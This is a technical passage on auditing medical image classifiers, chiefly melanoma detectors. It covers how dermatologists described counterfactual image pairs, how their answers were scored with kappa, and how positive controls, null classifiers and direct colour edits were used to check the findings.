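Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, described the pairs. They did not know which version the classifier had scored as malignant, because the software placed it on the left or right at random. An expert who knew would expect darker pigment in that image and might look harder for it. This precaution matters more because both dermatologists were co-authors of the study.

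The software also mixed the pairs from all five classifiers and showed them in random order. If the dermatologists had reviewed the pairs one classifier at a time, they might have become more practised or more tired. The later classifiers would then have seemed to rely on more or fewer attributes than the earlier ones.

Blinding cannot be complete in this kind of study, because a dermatologist who sees several signs of melanoma in one image can guess that the classifier gave it the higher score. The dermatologists also chose which image looked more like a melanoma before they recorded what differed, and having just chosen an image may make them more likely to notice suspicious features in it. An auditor could test for this by reversing the order of the two questions for half of the pairs.

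### From free text to a list of attributes

In the first stage, the dermatologists described each difference in their own words, which let them report unexpected attributes. They also recorded whether the attribute appeared only in image A, more in A, more in B or only in B, or whether it differed in a way that couldn't be ordered. The form had separate sections for the lesion, the surrounding skin and anything else, to remind them to look at the whole image.

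After each dermatologist had described 100 pairs, the team and the dermatologists grouped the descriptions into preset attributes. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became the prominence of skin grooves. In the second stage, the dermatologists could choose a preset attribute from a menu or type a new one. The menu was faster, gave more uniform answers, and saved the team from having to reconcile hundreds more free-text descriptions.

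The menu could only include attributes that had appeared in the first 100 pairs. Because the pairs were shuffled, about 20 of those would have come from each classifier. If an attribute differs in 5% of one classifier's pairs and nowhere else, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 shows it. In that case, the dermatologists would have had to notice it later without a prompt. A menu may also encourage experts to check for the attributes on it, so the same expert might record an attribute more often in the second stage than in the first. The team combined the answers from both stages.

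The final lists have 45 attributes for the dermoscopic images and 67 for the clinical ones. The clinical list has separate entries for the texture of the surrounding skin, its grooves, its wrinkles and its net-like patterns. It also has two almost identically worded entries for darker surrounding skin. How finely the experts divide attributes affects the results. If each of the four texture entries differed in 10% of pairs, with no overlap, none would look important, but a single texture entry would have a frequency of 40%. DeGrave acknowledges that there is no single correct way to group the descriptions. If auditors publish the original wording, other people can try a different grouping.

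### The time it takes

With 192 reference cases and five classifiers, there were 960 pairs. The dermatologists worked in sets of 20, and each set took about half an hour, or 90 seconds per pair. If each dermatologist described every pair, each completed 48 sets in about 24 hours of work. This estimate leaves out the time spent searching for artefacts and grouping the free text.

By the same arithmetic, a third dermatologist would have added another 24 hours of work. A sixth classifier would have added 192 pairs, or just under five hours per dermatologist, and required training two more generators. Specialists cost more per hour than graphics cards, but collecting more opinions on existing pairs would not have delayed the audit by weeks, as training can.

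### Turning descriptions into scores

The score for an attribute is the share of answers that record it, calculated separately for each direction:

s̄(c, a, d) = Σᵢ Σₑ s(e, c, a, d, i) / (number of pairs × number of experts)

Here s is 1 if expert e recorded that attribute a differed in direction d in pair i for classifier c, and 0 if not. "Only in the benign version" and "more in the benign version" both count as the benign direction, and the malignant direction works the same way.

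An attribute is *predominant* in one direction if its score there is more than twice its score in the other. Its reported frequency is then the higher score. Otherwise, it is the average of the two scores. The table applies these rules to invented counts for 100 pairs, each described by the same two experts, for a total of 200 answers.

| Attribute | More in the benign version (expert 1 + expert 2) | More in the malignant version (expert 1 + expert 2) | Scores: benign, malignant | Predominant direction | Reported frequency |
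|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion pigment | 6 + 4 | 70 + 60 | 0.05, 0.65 | Malignant | 65% |
| Hair | 30 + 20 | 10 + 8 | 0.25, 0.09 | Benign | 25% |
| Brown spots | 24 + 16 | 14 + 10 | 0.20, 0.12 | Neither | 16% |
| White spots | 3 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0.015, 0.005 | Benign | 1.5% |

The experts recorded a difference in brown spots in 32% of their answers, but the reported frequency is 16% because of the averaging. An attribute that pushes the classifier in different directions on different images therefore looks less common than it is.

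The result for white spots has the opposite fault, because it assigns a direction based on four answers from one expert. If each answer were a coin toss, four answers would split at least three to one in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes, so the twofold rule would give a predominant direction 62.5% of the time. With 60 independent answers, it would do so less than 1% of the time. The team chose a factor of two to avoid emphasising small differences, which works well for common attributes. For rare ones, an auditor should also require a minimum number of answers.

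Averaging over the experts can hide disagreement between them as well. The 25% for hair would be the same if one expert had recorded more hair in the benign version of 50 pairs and the other had never recorded it. DeGrave therefore also shows each dermatologist's results separately.

The main results cover only ten attributes for each collection, which the team selected by adding up each attribute's rank across the five classifiers. This favours attributes that several classifiers share. For example, an attribute that ranks 15th for all five (a total of 75) ranks ahead of one that is first for a single classifier and 40th for the other four (a total of 161). An auditor interested in one classifier should look at that classifier's own list. In the clinical images, darker images and cooler colours appear among the top ten only for SIIM-ISIC.

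### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The question about which image looks more like a melanoma gives a simple comparison between a dermatologist and a classifier. *Cohen's kappa* measures how often they agree, after allowing for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Since the malignant version appears on each side about half the time, a dermatologist who ignored the images would agree with the classifier on about half of the pairs. With pₑ at 0.5, agreement on 80 of 100 pairs gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6, and agreement on 40 gives −0.2.

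A high kappa means that the generated changes that raise the classifier's score also make the lesion look more like a melanoma to a dermatologist. It does not mean that the classifier is accurate, because both images are versions of the same lesion and neither has a true diagnosis. The classifier and the dermatologist may also agree for different reasons. Suppose the malignant version always has darker pigment and less hair, and the classifier responds to both. A dermatologist who judged by pigment alone would agree with it every time, so kappa would be 1 even though the classifier also depends on hair.

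The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers, except for ModelDerm. Agreement, measured by kappa, was highest for Scanoma on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. SIIM-ISIC, for instance, performed best on the clinical images even though it had not trained on any. Ranking the five classifiers by kappa would therefore give a different order from ranking them by how well they diagnose patients.

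Kappa can also measure agreement between experts on each attribute. Plotting each dermatologist's frequencies side by side, as DeGrave does, shows whether they reached the same overall conclusion, but not whether they noticed an attribute in the same pairs. Two experts could each record hair in 20% of pairs but never in the same pair. Raw agreement is misleading for rare attributes. If two experts each record white spots in 5 of 100 pairs, and only 2 of those pairs are the same, they agree on 94 pairs. But they would be expected to agree on 90.5% of pairs by chance, so kappa is only about 0.37.

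### What the dermatologists saw

The dermatologists recorded darker lesion pigment in most of the pairs, and more often than any other attribute, for every classifier and both kinds of image. The darker lesion was nearly always in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The table lists this and other important findings.

| Attribute | Where it was more prominent | Relation to dermatologists' practice |
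|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion pigment | Malignant versions, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Established sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant versions | Established sign |
| Irregular network of pigment lines | Malignant versions of dermoscopic images for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Established sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Possible sign of sun damage; not in diagnostic guidelines |
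| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign versions of dermoscopic images; sometimes malignant versions of clinical images | Not an established sign |
| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin | Benign versions for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier: benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | Not an established sign |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant versions of clinical images | Not an established sign |

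All five classifiers appear to use some of the same evidence as dermatologists, but they differ much more in how they respond to the surrounding skin. The pinkness often covered the whole image evenly, unlike the pinkness of inflamed skin. In *More than skin deep* (2024), an article about the audit from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave says the pinkness could come from the lighting or colour balance. A later experiment that shifted the colour of the photographs supported this explanation.

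The finding about skin texture shows why word choice matters. The preprint reports that "more textured skin", such as skin with visible grooves, was associated with benign predictions. The dissertation reports the same association for "reticulation", a net-like pattern. Grooves and reticulation are both among Scanoma's ten most frequent attributes for dermoscopic images, so an engineer who wanted to test the finding would have to know which one to alter.

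Experts can also suggest why a classifier relies on an attribute, but their suggestions do not establish the cause. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and co-author, says that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why some classifiers associated hair with malignancy in clinical images, but not why hair usually went with benign predictions in dermoscopic images. Checking an explanation for either pattern would require the training images, and the makers of the two apps have not published how they trained their classifiers.

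ModelDerm was the classifier that disagreed with the dermatologists. Its kappa was negative on dermoscopic images, where darker pigment tended to make its output more benign. Agreement was also poor on clinical images. ModelDerm was trained only on clinical images, which may explain its reversed response to pigment on dermoscopic ones. The finding would matter a great deal to a clinic that planned to use ModelDerm with a dermatoscope, and less to one that used it as its developers intended.

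The team also looked at individual errors. Scanoma labelled one harmless lesion malignant, and the counterfactuals suggested that this was because of its dark pigment and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists found the lesion worrying for the same reasons and would have taken a biopsy. Scanoma labelled another harmless lesion malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture. Both would count equally as errors, although a dermatologist might have made the first. ModelDerm missed a melanoma. The counterfactual it labelled malignant had lighter pigment, redder skin and less hair, but a dermatologist would not normally regard lighter pigment as more suspicious.

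Heatmaps would probably not have shown most of this. DeGrave and colleagues first tried three common heatmap techniques. They could infer only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and even that varied with the technique.

### Darker skin, shadow or a darker photograph

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical images and was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC. It could mean that a classifier is more likely to report melanoma in people with dark skin. But the dermatologists saw the darkening in different places. In some pairs it formed a rim that made the lesion look larger, in some it fell on areas in shadow, and in others it spread across all the skin.

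The preprint says the dermatologists "often" noted diffusely darker skin in malignant versions, and describes this as a bias that the audit uncovered. The dissertation says they noted it in "some" malignant versions and that the precise explanation remains unclear. By then the team had tried changing the brightness of the photographs in three ways, and the results depended heavily on the method. Both texts point out that sensitivity to lighting could also harm people with dark skin, since manufacturers often design cameras to expose light skin correctly. The dissertation's more cautious wording is better supported. The audit gives a reason to test for unequal treatment by skin tone, but does not demonstrate it.

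Recording the changes was difficult partly because the form asked experts to name an attribute, and some names imply a cause. The clinical list has separate entries for darker surrounding skin, a darker image and a darker shadow, but a dermatologist may not be able to tell these apart in a generated photograph. The form could instead ask where the image became darker and whether the lesion and any clothing also darkened. Experts would then record only what they can see, and a later experiment could test the cause.

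### Limits of the experts' descriptions

Two dermatologists are too few to show how much the findings depend on the choice of experts. These two usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. DeGrave notes that experts with other backgrounds might focus on different attributes, and that a dermoscopy specialist, for example, might concentrate on traditional pigment patterns. The number of photographs also limits precision. With 100 pairs, a frequency of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if the experts never disagree.

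How often experts record an attribute also doesn't measure how strongly it affects the classifier. The frequency also depends on how many photographs the attribute could apply to, how readily the generator changes it and how easily experts notice it. A subtle change can have a large effect on the output and still go unrecorded in most pairs. The dermatologists recorded pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs, but when the team shifted the colours directly, DeepDerm's output changed the most.

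The counts also treat each attribute separately. Suppose a classifier predicts melanoma only when a lesion has both dark pigment and an uneven border. The dermatologists would record both attributes in many pairs, and the scores would suggest two independent reasons, even though each attribute has an effect only when the other is present.

Experts never see some attributes change. The generator may rarely change the size of a lesion, and it has little opportunity to add features that are rare in the photographs, such as stitches. The images may also contain patterns that no one can describe. For example, neural networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult.

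An auditor can look for signs of patterns invisible to experts by counting the image pairs in which no expert records a difference. If the classifier scores one image at 0.05 and the other at 0.95, but both experts think the images are identical, the classifier is responding to something they cannot see. The count will be too low, however, because an invisible pattern often accompanies a visible change such as darker pigment, and the experts will then record the pigment.

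## Checking the findings with controls and direct interventions

In the dermatology audit, the lesions that the classifiers scored as benign often had more hair around them. This suggests that hair affects the classifiers' scores but doesn't establish it, because a generator that removes hair whenever it darkens a lesion would produce the same records even if a classifier responded only to pigment. DeGrave and colleagues argue that, with their modified generator, every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. That claim is too strong if the generator still changes some attributes together, but they also ran an experiment to check one of their findings.

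An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on an attribute by changing only that attribute in real images. If nobody knows how to do that, the auditor can run the whole audit on classifiers trained to rely on a known attribute and check whether the audit reveals it.

### Shifting the colour of real photographs

The dermatologists had reported that the skin in some counterfactuals was pinker. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues changed the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs. They converted each one to CIELUV, a colour system that describes a pixel by its lightness, L\*, and two colour coordinates, u\* and v\*. Roughly speaking, a higher u\* is redder and a higher v\* is yellower. They then added the same offset to every pixel and converted the photograph back:

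(L\*, u\*, v\*) → (L\*, u\* + 20 cos θ, v\* + 20 sin θ)

The angle θ sets the tint, and lightness stays the same. At θ = 0°, for example, u\* rises by 20 and v\* does not change. The team chose 20 by eye, as a visible shift that might still occur in a real photograph. Each classifier scored the originals and the shifted versions.

Making the photographs pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' records had suggested. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect using real photographs instead of generated images. The offset tinted the lesion as well as the skin around it, much as a camera's white balance does, so the classifiers may be responding to the lighting or the camera rather than the patient's skin.

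The colour shift worked because a formula can change a photograph's colour without altering anything else. Removing an irregular network of pigment lines while preserving the lesion's colour and border would mean redrawing that part of the lesion, and a program that did this would be another generator with the same risk of entanglement. Even brightness was difficult, since the team's three ways of changing it gave very different results. The colour shift therefore checked only one of the 45 attributes on the dermoscopic list.

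Researchers have tried to extend direct editing to other changes. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) proposes changing only the suspected shortcut in a chest X-ray, such as a pacemaker or a chest drain, and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes. *RoentMod* (2025) also edits chest X-rays to look for shortcuts. It criticises an earlier editing method for producing hallucinations and for not being evaluated by radiologists. Edited X-rays need that evaluation because if the software leaves a smudge when it removes a chest drain, the smudge could also affect the classifier's confidence.

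### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

In a known-answer test, researchers start with a classifier trained to rely on a feature they have chosen. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background instead. They ran similar tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

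Before testing any explanations, they checked that each network had learned its shortcut. They added the tag to untagged images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the tagged class. If 180 of 200 switched, the score would be 0.90. They treated a network as reliant on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

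The explanations tested did not include counterfactuals. Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur. In a study with 200 participants, those who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Other participants, who knew what to look for, rejected a faulty model with only one method, which was based on concept activation vectors.

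*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposed comparing explanations from models with and without a shortcut. Later work has planted shortcuts to test counterfactual methods. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals* proposes training classifiers on three datasets in which the shortcut predicts the label to different degrees. A good method should report more reliance on the shortcut as the correlation rises. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) induces false correlations in a classifier and detects them.

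*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) adds a hospital marker to chest X-rays that a classifier reads together with a written report. The text was the dominant influence in 71.7% of cases without the marker, while the image was dominant in 77.7% with it. At one threshold, the paper's method detected 81.0% of the shortcuts planted in text, with false alarms in 4.4% of cases on one dataset and 6.7% on the other. The reference cases that defined normal behaviour included four examples of each shortcut, so the test was not quite a search for unknown shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants shortcuts at four rates and tests whether the importance a method assigns to real attributes falls as the model comes to depend on the shortcut. Its own method tracked the decline on both datasets, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, while none of the three variants of a competing method did so reliably.

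A pasted tag is easy to detect because it is separate from the rest of the image. Finding one does not show that a method would also find a dependence on pigment, which overlaps with everything else in a lesion.

### A generator with seven knobs

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an audit can find a known dependence on attributes that dermatologists use. The researchers trained a diffusion model on dermoscopic photographs from the ISIC 2020 collection, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. With each photograph, the model received seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each item on the seven-point checklist: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred).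 After training, a user can enter any seven numbers and get a matching picture of a lesion. The researchers call each number a *knob*.

Experts had not labelled the ISIC 2020 photographs for these attributes, so the team used a neural network, evaluator A, to estimate the numbers. It was trained on Derm7pt, a smaller collection with expert labels. Using evaluator A to judge images made from its own scores would have been circular, so the team separately trained evaluator B on the same expert labels to measure what each knob changed.

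To audit a classifier, the team generated images of a lesion while raising one of the seven numbers from 0 to 1 in steps. They kept the other six numbers, the random noise and the intended average colour fixed. They recorded the change in the classifier's *logit*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability it gives to melanoma. A rise of 3.12 would take p from 10% to about 72%. They repeated this from four starting points. Two used the scores of real benign and melanoma photographs, with 64 sequences of images each, and two used artificial prototypes with extreme scores.

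Here, unlike in Progressive Exaggeration, the audited classifier does not influence how the images change. The same set of images can therefore test any number of classifiers, and an auditor with query access could use it. As with StylEx, the result is how much a classifier's output changes, so the images need not reverse its decision.

About 80% of the first prototype images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. The team traced this to the random noise from which the diffusion model starts, whose average largely determined the average colour of the finished image. Correcting the noise reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The correction mattered because changing only the intended colour moved the melanoma classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

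### Measuring entanglement

Evaluator B's scores show that the knobs change more than one attribute at a time. Compared with the real photographs' scores, the pigmentation knob raised the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the blue-whitish veil score by 7.2 and the streaks score by 3.2. The regression knob raised the veil score by 2.2 standard deviations, and the vascular knob lowered the pigment network score by 1.1.

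The standard deviations come from real test photographs. A veil is rare, so its scores probably vary little, and a rise of 7.2 standard deviations may be a modest change in the score itself. A classifier could still respond to that change.

Rahman and colleagues called a knob *target-dominant* if it raised its own attribute's score more than any other knob did. The pigmentation knob meets this standard because it raised the pigmentation score by 3.2, more than any other knob, even though it changed the veil score more. The knobs for pigment network, vascular structures and regression also met the standard from all four starting points, while those for veil, streaks, and dots and globules did not. A target-dominant knob can still change other attributes, so a classifier's response to it can't be attributed to the target attribute alone.

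To separate the causes, the team fitted a regression predicting each change in a classifier's logit from the changes in evaluator B's seven scores and in average colour. For the six melanoma classifiers in the main analysis, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the response to the pigmentation knob, less than either pigmentation or colour. In the 31 sequences where the pigmentation score rose more than any other, the knob still raised the logit in all six classifiers. These results suggest that the veil was not the main cause. However, the regression explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the logit changes, so the classifiers may have responded to changes that evaluator B does not measure.

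Entanglement can also hide a dependence. The vascular knob raised the six classifiers' logits by only 0.29 on average. According to the regression, the vascular change itself added between 0.40 and 1.25, but the knob also lowered other scores, which took away between 0.12 and 0.77. An auditor who looked only at the total would have concluded that the classifiers depend little on blood vessels, and so missed a probable reason for their outputs.

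### A positive control that had learned something else

Before auditing any classifiers, Rahman and colleagues wrote down a rule for deciding whether the audit worked. They trained two classifiers as positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for veil. Each learned to distinguish the quarter of the training images with the highest scores for its attribute from the quarter with the lowest. For each control, the matching knob had to have the largest positive, statistically significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. The rule also limited how strongly a null classifier could respond.

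The audit was not valid by its own rule, because the veil control failed from all four starting points, although the pigmentation control passed from all of them.

The problem lay partly in the control, because very few lesions have a veil. Only 41 of the 33,126 photographs had a veil score of 0.5 or more, and half scored below about 0.0004, so sorting the images by veil score separated them mostly by other attributes. The top and bottom quarters differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in pigment network. Training on these groups was therefore unlikely to teach a network much about veils. In the audit, the vascular and pigmentation knobs each moved the network's logit by 4.9 and the veil knob moved it by only 1.2, which is plausibly an accurate description of what the network had learned.

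Rahman and colleagues fixed the design by *matching*. For each image that scored high on the target attribute, they looked for one that scored low on it but had similar scores on the other six attributes and the same melanoma label. A network trained on these pairs can't easily succeed by using the other six attributes, because they are almost equally common in both groups. The matched groups differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target attribute and by no more than 0.158 in any other.

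The team made four matched controls for each of the four attributes with target-dominant knobs, and the audit identified the right attribute in all 16. But evaluator A supplied both the labels for these controls and the numbers used to make the knobs. If it mistook dark hair for pigmentation, the knob would add dark hair and the control would respond to dark hair, so the audit would pass the test without having identified pigmentation.

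The team therefore built new controls from evaluator B's scores. Matching left 154 pairs of training images for pigment network, 190 for vascular structures and 109 for pigmentation. Regression had only 37, below the team's minimum of 50, so they couldn't test it. The audit identified the right attribute in all 12 of the new controls. Agreement between the two sets of labels makes a shared error less likely but does not rule it out, because both evaluators learned from the same Derm7pt images.

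The 28 successes also overstate the evidence, because the four controls for each attribute learned from the same pairs and differed only in network design or random seed. Counted by attribute, the audit passed for three attributes with both sets of labels and for a fourth with only one set. Rahman and colleagues devised the rules for matched controls after the first rule had failed. They wrote each rule into the code before the run that tested it, but did not register any of them externally.

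### Concept activation vectors on the same controls

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that stands for an attribute. To find the one for pigmentation, a program records the network's internal activations for strongly pigmented lesions and for randomly chosen ones, then fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The vector is the direction that points most directly from the random group's side to the pigmented side. *Testing with CAVs* (TCAV) then asks how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's output:

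TCAV score = share of images for which g · v > 0

Here v is the vector and g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations. If the step raises the logit for 100 of 166 images, the score is 0.60. TCAV needs no generated images, but it needs access to the network's internals.

| Method | Matched controls labelled by evaluator A | Matched controls labelled by evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
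| Audit with the seven knobs | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, the team's implementation | 11 of 16 | Not tested |
| TCAV, from the Captum software library | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Regression on real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12, but circular |

TCAV did poorly partly because of where the team applied it. In the last layers of two of the three network designs, the gradient is the same for every image, so any single run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. The methods also had different pass rules. The comparison is therefore evidence only against these implementations at these layers, which is all Rahman and colleagues claim.

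The last row of the table shows a simple regression of each classifier's logits on evaluator B's scores and average colour for real photographs, with no generator. It also identified every target, which is awkward for the audit. Regression struggles when attributes occur together, but matching had largely removed those correlations from the controls' training images. The melanoma classifiers learned from ordinary images, in which the attributes do occur together, and there the two methods disagreed. In the regression, vascular structures had the largest coefficient of the seven attributes for all six classifiers, whereas in the audit the pigmentation knob had a much larger effect than the vascular one. Matched controls can therefore show that a method finds a known target, but not how well it handles correlated attributes.

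### Null classifiers and the standardised margin

A method that always reported pigmentation would pass every positive control for pigmentation. Null classifiers expose such a method because they are trained on shuffled labels and can learn nothing real about melanoma. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used the same idea, training networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Some of the resulting heatmaps still highlighted parts of the image that an analyst could have mistaken for a sensible explanation.

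Rahman and colleagues first used a single null classifier, which gave a falsely reassuring result. Its largest response was 0.023 times the melanoma classifiers' typical largest response, far below the limit of 0.25, but its outputs hardly varied on any image. When the team divided each classifier's responses by the standard deviation of its logits on real photographs, the ratio rose to 0.47.

They then trained 17 more null classifiers. Across all 18, the significance test flagged 13% of the combinations of classifier, knob and starting point as positive and significant. Eleven of the 18 responded most strongly to the pigmentation knob, and four of them would have qualified as pigmentation controls under the rule for positive controls. If each null classifier has a 4 in 18 chance of passing, independently of the others, at least three in a group of four would pass about 4% of the time.

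The test checked whether a network responds consistently to a change in an image, but the auditor wants to know whether the classifier responds more than a network that had nothing to learn. A network trained on shuffled labels still responds to some changes, and 64 sequences can be enough to show that the response is consistent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for comparing against such a network. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. According to the paper, correcting for the number of tests removes the easy false alarms and leaves effects that are large compared with chance but ordinary for a randomised network.

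To make the comparison, Rahman and colleagues calculated a *standardised margin*:

margin = (effect of the target knob − largest effect of any other knob) / standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Classifier | Target knob | Strongest other knob | Standard deviation of logits | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control with widely spread outputs | +6.0 | +2.4 | 4.0 | (6.0 − 2.4) / 4.0 = 0.90 |
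| Positive control with closely grouped outputs | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Null classifier | +0.5 | +0.4 | 1.0 | (0.5 − 0.4) / 1.0 = 0.10 |

The second positive control looks like the null classifier when judged by the target knob alone. The margin distinguishes them because it accounts for how specific the response is and how much the classifier's outputs normally vary. Similarly, three pigmentation controls in the real data moved by less than one logit but had margins between 0.63 and 0.99.

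The real margins separated the matched controls from every null classifier in all 8 cases for both pigment network and vascular structures, and in 7 of 8 for pigmentation. For regression structures, the margins were between −0.06 and 0.04, so the four regression controls that had passed the original rule barely favoured their own knob over the next one. The team devised the margin after seeing the results, so another study should test it with a threshold fixed in advance.

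The null classifiers also provide a baseline for the findings about melanoma. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the logit of all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, and of all six trained on a different collection, HAM10000, by 4.01. In standardised units, the six ISIC 2020 classifiers in the main analysis had an average response of 1.01, about four times the null classifiers' average of 0.23. However, the most responsive null classifiers were close to that level, with a 95th percentile of 0.88. With 18 null classifiers, the smallest possible tail probability is 1/19, or about 0.053, so getting a result below 0.05 requires at least 20. The null classifiers may also have been a weak baseline, because the team stopped training when performance on held-out images stopped improving, which would tend to happen early with shuffled labels.

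The result for pigmentation agrees with the dermatology audit, which used a different kind of generator. The result for regression structures did not hold for the HAM10000 classifiers, only one of which responded clearly.

No dermatologist looked at the generated images, so the study tests the generator and the statistics but not whether experts would notice the changes or name them correctly. Evaluator B is a weak substitute for a dermatologist on one important point. On photographs from another clinic, it barely distinguished atypical pigment networks, which suggest melanoma, from typical ones (area under the curve 0.58).

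The same design could test the experts. An auditor could make counterfactual pairs for a matched control and a null classifier, then mix them, unlabeled, into the set the dermatologists describe. If the dermatologists recorded darker pigment in 60% of the pairs for the audited model and 50% of those for the null classifier, the 60% would be much weaker evidence that the audited model relies on pigment than it would seem on its own.

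### An order for the checks

Problems with the images undermine any control that uses them, so it makes sense to check the generator first.

1. Retrain the generator from a new random start, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and have experts check on a sample of its images whether the same attributes vary.
2. Measure the images with a second evaluator that did not supply the generator's labels, preferably one trained on different data. Record every attribute that changes, including the unintended ones.
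3. Train matched controls for each attribute that the audit report will name, and check with both evaluators that the groups are balanced. If there are too few pairs, report the attribute as untested.
4. Train null classifiers with the same recipe as the controls and compare standardised margins. Twenty are affordable when one generator serves every classifier. With Progressive Exaggeration, each needs its own generator, so one or two may have to do.
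5. Change the attribute directly in real images if a formula or a clean edit can do it. Colour, ruler marks and hospital tags are good candidates. For a pigment network, the evidence from the controls may be the best available.

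## Deciding whether a feature is legitimate and correcting the model

Suppose the checks confirm that a skin-lesion classifier gives lower melanoma scores when more hair surrounds the lesion. The auditor still has to decide whether the classifier should respond to hair. That depends on why hair predicts the diagnosis in the training data, which counterfactuals can't explain because they describe the classifier, not the patients.

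### Why a feature predicts the label

A *sound sign* is a feature that specialists already accept as evidence for the label. A *stand-in* predicts the label only because it correlates with something else about the person, such as age or sex. A *product of data collection* comes from how someone took the images or selected the patients. A feature is *unexplained* if nobody knows why it predicts the label, so it could be a discovery or a mistake. The table gives an example of each from Lang and colleagues, who used StylEx to find the attributes that change a classifier's output.

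| Kind of feature | Change in the image | Prediction that became more likely | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound sign | Spokes running from the edge of the lens towards its centre | Cataract | The spokes are a form of cataract |
| Stand-in | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner |
| Product of data collection | Darker chest X-ray | Abnormal X-ray | Hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and the exposure varies more |
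| Unexplained | Paler eyelid margins | High blood sugar | Possibly a gland disease associated with diabetes |

A feature that stands in for another can produce correct predictions. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 women, half of whom wear eyeliner, and 100 men, none of whom do. If 12% of the women have low haemoglobin, whether or not they wear eyeliner, and 3% of the men do, then 12% of the people with eyeliner have it, compared with 6% of everyone else. A classifier that detects eyeliner would do better than chance. But a doctor already knows the patient's sex, so eyeliner adds no information, and the classifier would underestimate the risk for women who don't wear it.

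An auditor who suspects that a feature is only a stand-in can compare people who are alike in the suspected cause and check whether the feature still predicts the label. In the example, eyeliner makes no difference to the rate of low haemoglobin among the women alone. For the dark X-rays, the auditor would compare darker and lighter images from portable machines only.

Whether a feature is legitimate can depend on where people use the model. A dark X-ray, like the trace of the emergency-room device in the pneumonia example, may keep predicting illness in the hospital that supplied the training data but not elsewhere.

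### How an expert panel explains a feature

Three of Lang and colleagues' eight tasks used photographs of the outside of the eye to detect cataract, low haemoglobin and high blood sugar. Another three used photographs of the retina to predict smoking, high blood pressure and sex, and the last two used chest X-rays to predict abnormality and race.

For each attribute, the clinicians on the panel first named the visual signal, such as thicker eyeliner. The whole panel, including the social scientists and engineers, then proposed reasons it might help the classifier, paying particular attention to attributes that could reflect bias in the data. Finally, the panel listed hypotheses for researchers to test against the literature or in new studies. Separating description from explanation is sensible because a radiologist may recognise a change in bone density without knowing which social conditions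 could have caused it.

The eyeliner case shows what the other disciplines contribute. An ophthalmologist could see the make-up, but explaining why it affected the prediction required thinking about who wears it. The panel's explanation had some support, because the classifier also predicted sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its score for female. The panel concluded that developers would have to deal with this confounding before anyone used such a model. The panel also asked whether the association would hold for other colours of eyeliner or for darker skin. The classifier had also learned a medically sound sign, since less prominent blood vessels on the white of the eye raised its score for low haemoglobin.

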